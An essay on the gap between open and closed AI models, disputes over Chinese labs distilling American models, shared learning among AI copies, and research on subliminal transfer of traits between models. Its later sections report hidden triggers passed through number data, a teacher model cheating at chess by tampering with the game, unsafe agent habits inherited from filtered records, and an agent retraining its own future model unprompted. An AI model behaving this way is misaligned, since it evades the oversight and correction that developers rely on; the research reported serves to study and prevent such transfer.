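A model can be close behind on general tests but far behind on a particular skill. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on hacking in tests by the British and American governments, while top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, had matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a lag of about five months. AISI considers the gap broadly unchanged, but adds that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

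Epoch AI thinks its estimate of how far open models lag is probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. FutureSearch reports that US government testers, using less public tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so no index can include them.

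Performance also moves into smaller models quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. In its index, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scores 148.7, close to the 150.0 of the full GPT-5, released seven months earlier. But an average score can hide some of what small models lose. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on tests that require recalling many facts.

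### Copying or independent discovery?

A short lag doesn't show how the followers caught up. Suppose two developers make the same discoveries independently, but one always gets its chips four months later. Its models will trail by four months even though it copied nothing. If it starts getting chips sooner, the gap will shrink, again without any copying.

Release dates can mislead too. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If closed developers spend longer on safety testing, open models will appear to catch up faster even if the time between closed and open models finishing training stays the same.

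In a middle case, a developer works out the method for itself but knows from a competitor's success that the effort is worthwhile. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, though they had limited information about how OpenAI made it. Newcomers trying to catch up with open models had more help, because they could download DeepSeek's weights and read its papers. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that many Chinese companies needed only six months to reach roughly the level of the best open models, and that some had started work on their own models only after DeepSeek's success.

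Copying can be unintentional. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek said it had trained its base model on web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but had not deliberately added such answers.

### The dispute over distillation

DeepSeek was responding to OpenAI, which said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic made more detailed claims in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models, but complained that these companies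 had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September, Anthropic made similar accusations against seven China-based laboratories, according to ThePrint. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total for all three companies.

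The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it greatly reduced the time and money needed to train a leading model.

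Some of the advisory's dates conflict. The agencies place DeepSeek's campaign for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of distilled models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Most of the listed models are newer than the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The claim about Kimi K3 is possible, but Fable 5 came out in June and Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3 by 17 July, so Fable's answers could have been used only in the last few weeks of training.

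China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after its release. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. This reply defends distillation, but Anthropic had complained mainly about fraudulent accounts.

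### How much did distillation help?

The number of exchanges shows how much text a company collected, but not how much its models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to train small models on R1's answers. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it takes to distill R1.

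Epoch AI also tried to estimate the compute that distillation saves. Judging by the Qwen models that learned from R1, it saves several times the original training compute on a science test and far more than that on a mathematics test. The saving is probably smaller for general ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat similar models using a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements may explain part of that. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow but not close the roughly tenfold difference in compute between the leading American companies and their Chinese competitors.

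More direct evidence would come from cutting off a company's access and seeing whether its progress slows. This may have happened to Z.AI, which planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. It missed the date, though it did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. If so, Z.AI was relying on other companies' outputs enough that losing access to them slowed its work. But this is one anonymous account, and a model with about 3 trillion weights could run late for many reasons.

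### What governments did

In memorandum NSTM-4, the White House science office classed foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat and judged existing computer fraud and trade secret laws inadequate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). The bill would create a public list of companies that carry out such campaigns.

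Critics of the bill objected that its definition of distillation relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can rewrite at will. They wanted the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also wanted a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, and protection for open-source work and safety research. These changes seem sensible, because a researcher who breaks a website's rules while testing a model is doing something quite different from a company running thousands of false accounts.

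The bill had still not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it and the government to sanction the companies involved. A separate bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on preventing distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

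The most forceful measure so far is a US Commerce Department rule that, since 19 November, has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company usually puts out a major release every six months, and that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Those estimates suggest that compute limits Moonshot at least as much as access to other companies' models does.

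Lawfare argues that restrictions on access to models are unlikely to work unless they amount to an outright ban, because reselling access is too profitable. It describes action against particular companies as more promising, but likely to become entangled in wider US-China trade relations.

### Will AI workforces learn as one?

Within one company, none of these barriers apply. In a January 2025 essay on fully automated companies, Dwarkesh Patel argued that people think too much about how clever each AI will be and overlook the advantages AIs have as a group. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he wrote that "they can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed". Hinton's case for digital intelligence rests on the same property. As a claim about learning, the argument needs four premises:

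1. A company can copy a trained AI worker very cheaply.
2. Each copy learns from its own work.
3. The company can combine what the copies learn and give it to all of them.
4. What one copy learns is useful to the others.

If all four hold, a thousand copies could learn in a day what one worker would need almost three years to learn.

Copying a model's weights takes little compute, but every working copy uses chips that could be serving customers or testing new training methods. AI companies already use most of their compute for experiments. A company's chips therefore limit how many copies it can run, and a competitor with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies of a similar model.

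Learning on the job is currently the weakest premise. In Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Patel himself wrote in June 2025 that language models' inability to improve with practice, as human employees do, was a major obstacle to their usefulness. He also expected solving this to have a sudden effect, because one model could then combine what all its copies had learned in different jobs.

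Companies can already combine lessons in favourable conditions, as Cursor does for code editing. But most deployed copies work for customers who want to keep their data private. Two competing banks may rent the same model, and neither wants its copies' lessons to reach the other. Unless both agree to share, their copies will learn separately or not at all. A developer's own research agents don't have this restriction, because the developer owns everything they see.

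In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can gather all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns particular times and places. A coding agent's lessons are often local too. For example, it may learn which test in one company's program fails at random, and training every copy on that lesson would be useless at best.

A workforce of copies can gain a lot from sharing even if few of its lessons are general. Suppose each of 1,000 copies learns 100 lessons a month, and only one in 100 is useful to the other copies. Each copy then has its own 100 lessons and 999 from the others, about 11 times as many as it would have alone. That is far less than a thousandfold gain, and duplicates would reduce it further, but no human workforce can pass on lessons so completely.

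The gain should be largest where the copies do similar work for one owner, as in AI research. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that leading companies' use of their own models to speed up research was having a perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive effect. It expects the effect to grow within a few years, which could widen the gap between companies even if their shares of the world's compute stay the same.

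## Do faults and unwanted traits spread by the same routes?

Every route that carries skills between agents can also carry faults. A copy of a model's weights includes whatever flaws training left in them, and a student that imitates a teacher's answers learns to repeat the wrong ones. Removing bad examples from the teacher's outputs may not prevent this. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a trait from data that contain no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning.

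### A preference learned from numbers

In their best-known experiment, the teacher was a language model instructed to love owls and asked to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical request, which lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more numbers of at most three digits. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. The student started from the same base model, trained on the remaining replies and never saw the instruction about owls.

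After this training, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students that trained on numbers from the same model without the instruction showed no such change. Putting the teacher's numbers into a model's context instead of training on them did not pass on the preference either.

Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that had learned to behave harmfully. According to a Nature Asia press release on the study, *LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない*, students of these teachers gave harmful answers even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

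The effect depended largely on the teacher and student having the same base model. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 did not pick up the love of owls.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which a teacher and a student start with the same weights and each takes one small gradient step. The teacher goes first, and its step lowers some loss $L_T$, such as one that penalizes not preferring owls. The student then takes a step towards the updated teacher's outputs, on any inputs. To a first approximation, this step either lowers the student's own $L_T$ or leaves it unchanged.

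Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the proof. Let $J$ be a table of how much each output that the student copies would change if each weight rose slightly. Since $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs have changed by about $J\Delta$. If the student minimises the squared difference from those outputs, its weights move by

$$\delta=\eta J^\top J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

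The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. The teacher moved in the direction that lowers $L_T$ fastest, so any small step partly in that direction also lowers $L_T$.

Suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, with an owl score of $u+2v$ and a number output of $u-v$. The teacher adds 0.1 to $u$ and 0.2 to $v$, which raises its owl score by 0.5 and incidentally lowers its number output by 0.1. To match the new number output, the student's gradient step lowers $u$ by 0.05 and raises $v$ by 0.05. This raises the student's owl score by 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's gain, although the student trained only on the number output. In a network with an owl score of $2u+v$, the same step would lower the score by 0.05.

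The theorem guarantees very little about real training. It gives no minimum size for the effect, which is zero if the outputs the student copies don't reflect the teacher's change. It covers only the first training step, because later steps start from different weights. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, in which an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour but not its weights.

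The effect can persist over many training steps in a small image network. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, using a network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student started with the same random weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then read 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

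At most steps, the student's gradient had a very small component in the direction that improves digit reading. Kitkana and Arora removed this component whenever it appeared. Digit-reading accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains that noise works better than real images here because it affects more of the network's internal signals, so the teacher's responses to it reveal more of what training changed.

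Ordinary outputs reveal less about the teacher. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to read digits correctly but to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students to copy only the teachers' digit outputs on digit images. Very small, fully connected students made the clothing error about 41% as often as their teachers. Wider networks passed on less of the error, and convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none.

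### How dependable is the effect?

Results with open-weight language models have varied, and researchers have disagreed about the cause. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models with LoRA adapters of different ranks. Preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when the team trained every weight, so the team concluded that the effect was a by-product of adapters.

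Feng and colleagues traced the pattern to using one step size for all ranks, since small adapters need larger steps. With the best step size for each rank, the smallest adapters transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced strong transfer.

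Their explanation is that a student with plenty of spare capacity can memorise a few thousand sequences one by one. With a tiny adapter or many more sequences, it has to find a simple change that makes all of them more likely, and adopting the teacher's preference seems to be such a change. Penalties that keep the weights near their starting values also strengthened the transfer. Developers often use such penalties to limit side effects, but they could make this one worse.

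Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the context. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under Qwen's standard instructions mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under those instructions, but in only 13% without them. A safety test that uses different instructions from the training data could therefore miss an inherited trait.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student must have in common. They used versions of the small language model Pythia-160M that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical gain in those cases.

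| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Traits can therefore transfer without a shared base model, but the effect is usually tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language skills.

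The base model mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities on the students' own text. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This transfer is easier to explain, because a teacher with that preference gives the word "bear" a higher probability even where the text never mentions one. Excluding animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

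A preference can also pass between model families through filtered prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model with a preference answers everyday questions and a filter removes every answer that refers to the teacher's favourite. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers. People and models could often detect these traces, so the transfer may be ordinary learning from subtle hints.

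### What carries the trait?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a simple explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal signals in a roughly constant direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student can reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it prefer cats.

To test this, they cancelled the shift in trained students, which removed more than half of the preference. They also added such shifts directly to an untrained model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the shift did not create a preference, and preferences for these animals did not pass through numbers either. Different base models represent an animal in different directions, which would explain why numbers from one model rarely affect another.

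The link between animals and numbers seems to be an accident of each model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared made the transfer substantially stronger. Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. They generated random sequences that preserved only these frequencies, and the sequences passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models. In the larger OLMo models, they passed on only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers must matter more there.

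A single constant shift can't explain everything that passes this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60% in the best version, while the best constant shift they could find reached 49%. For counts larger than those in the teacher's training, the student got 11% right and the constant shift got none.

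A hidden trigger also transferred. The teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student answered in French to 23.5% of requests with women's names and to none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its student, trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for control students.

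Some of these results required the student to match the teacher's probabilities instead of training on its text. For example, when a teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function, a student that matched the teacher's probabilities learned part of the function, while a student that trained on its text learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function.

The effect also occurs with images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), students of a biased teacher chose the teacher's favourite image in 40.4% of cases, compared with 30.5% for control students. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) connected an image generator to a student that had learned an animal preference from numbers. The generator then drew that animal more often.

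Agents can also inherit unsafe habits from records that look safe. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used a teacher that responded to access problems by trying chmod first, a command that changes who may read or alter a file. Its students picked up the habit from safe records with the telltale words removed.

### A habit that spread in plain view

Rewards can also start a fault that later training spreads. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often, starting with GPT-5.1. One cause was that the reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional writing style, favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may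 be hilarious*.

The habit then appeared in answers that did not use the personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. Anyone could see the goblins, but the habit lasted through several versions because a single goblin in an answer seemed harmless.

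### One fault in every copy

Copies of one model have the same faults from the start. Suppose a model misreads one kind of payment record in 100. If a company uses 1,000 models with unrelated faults, about ten of them will misread any given record. If it uses 1,000 copies of one model, all of them will misread one kind in 100 and none will misread the rest. The average number of errors is the same, but the copies make their errors together, so an attacker who finds a record that one copy misreads can use it against every copy. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described an experiment in which an agent doing routine software maintenance retrained the model that later instances of it would use, without being instructed to.

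Using models from several developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

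If $n$ forecasters have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

At the models' average correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

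The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from other studies. Some shared error is also unavoidable in forecasting. If three good forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three are wrong in the same direction.

Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem because the right answer is fixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one collection of test results, this happened 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did more accurate models.

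This weakens schemes in which one model checks another. Suppose a coding model gets 10% of its patches wrong and a checker misses 10% of the faulty ones. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the fault, 1% of all patches are faulty and get through. But if 60% of the faults come from a misunderstanding the checker shares, those all get through, and the total rises to 6.4%.

A second copy of the same model can still catch slips, since it may not repeat them. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that both copies make every time, such as treating code 200 as proof that a payment succeeded. A test that sends a failed payment through the program can expose this error because the result doesn't depend on what either copy has learned.

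### False lessons in shared memories

A false note can spread faster than a fault in the weights, because other agents can use it as soon as one agent saves it. In the payment case, one false note advised agents to slow down their requests. Suppose the requests come too fast on only one day in ten. On the other nine days, payments go through whether or not an agent follows the advice. If 100 agents try it on different days and none slows its requests enough, the store will contain about 90 successes for the note. A system that ranks notes by successes will place it above the right answer, which one agent found yesterday.

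Those 90 successes provide almost no evidence that the note helps, since agents that ignored it would have done equally well on the same days. Also recording results without the advice can reduce this problem. Asking another model whether the note sounds right is a weaker check if both models would accept the same wrong explanation.

Adding lessons to a shared memory can do harm. In *EpiCon*, lessons from a weaker system lowered Codex's score on one document benchmark. Codex's average across all the benchmarks still rose, so the average alone would not have shown the harm. The lessons were not necessarily false, since advice that suits one system can mislead another.

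### Corrections spread too

A developer that repairs a model's weights can install the new version on all its servers and so correct every copy it runs.

OpenAI's goblins show that a correction can reach one model but miss another already in training. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that had favoured the creatures. Goblin mentions then fell sharply in GPT-5.4, according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's context not to mention goblins, which did not require another training run.

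Distillation can also transfer repairs. Thinking Machines used it to restore most of Qwen3-8B's lost skill at following instructions. But a developer must know about a fault to repair it, and filtering the data may not reveal an inherited trait. Amjith and colleagues therefore looked for the trait in the student's weights, and their method identified it for nearly every student, including some whose generated images showed no sign of it.

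Prevention is harder. Kitkana and Arora tested a method that keeps the student close to its starting behaviour early in training and gradually relaxes that constraint. In their digit experiment, the student still acquired 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without the method. Choosing a teacher with a different base model should help more when the data are number sequences, though Tang and colleagues' results suggest that it would not block every trait.

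Repairing a model doesn't fix the copies and student models that others have already made from it. Companies that downloaded the faulty weights keep the fault until they install the new version, and a student model that learned the fault must be corrected separately. Deleting a false note from a shared store is quicker, but agents may already have acted on it. A bad repair would reach every copy as quickly as a good one, so a developer can install a repair on a few copies first and compare their work with that of the rest.
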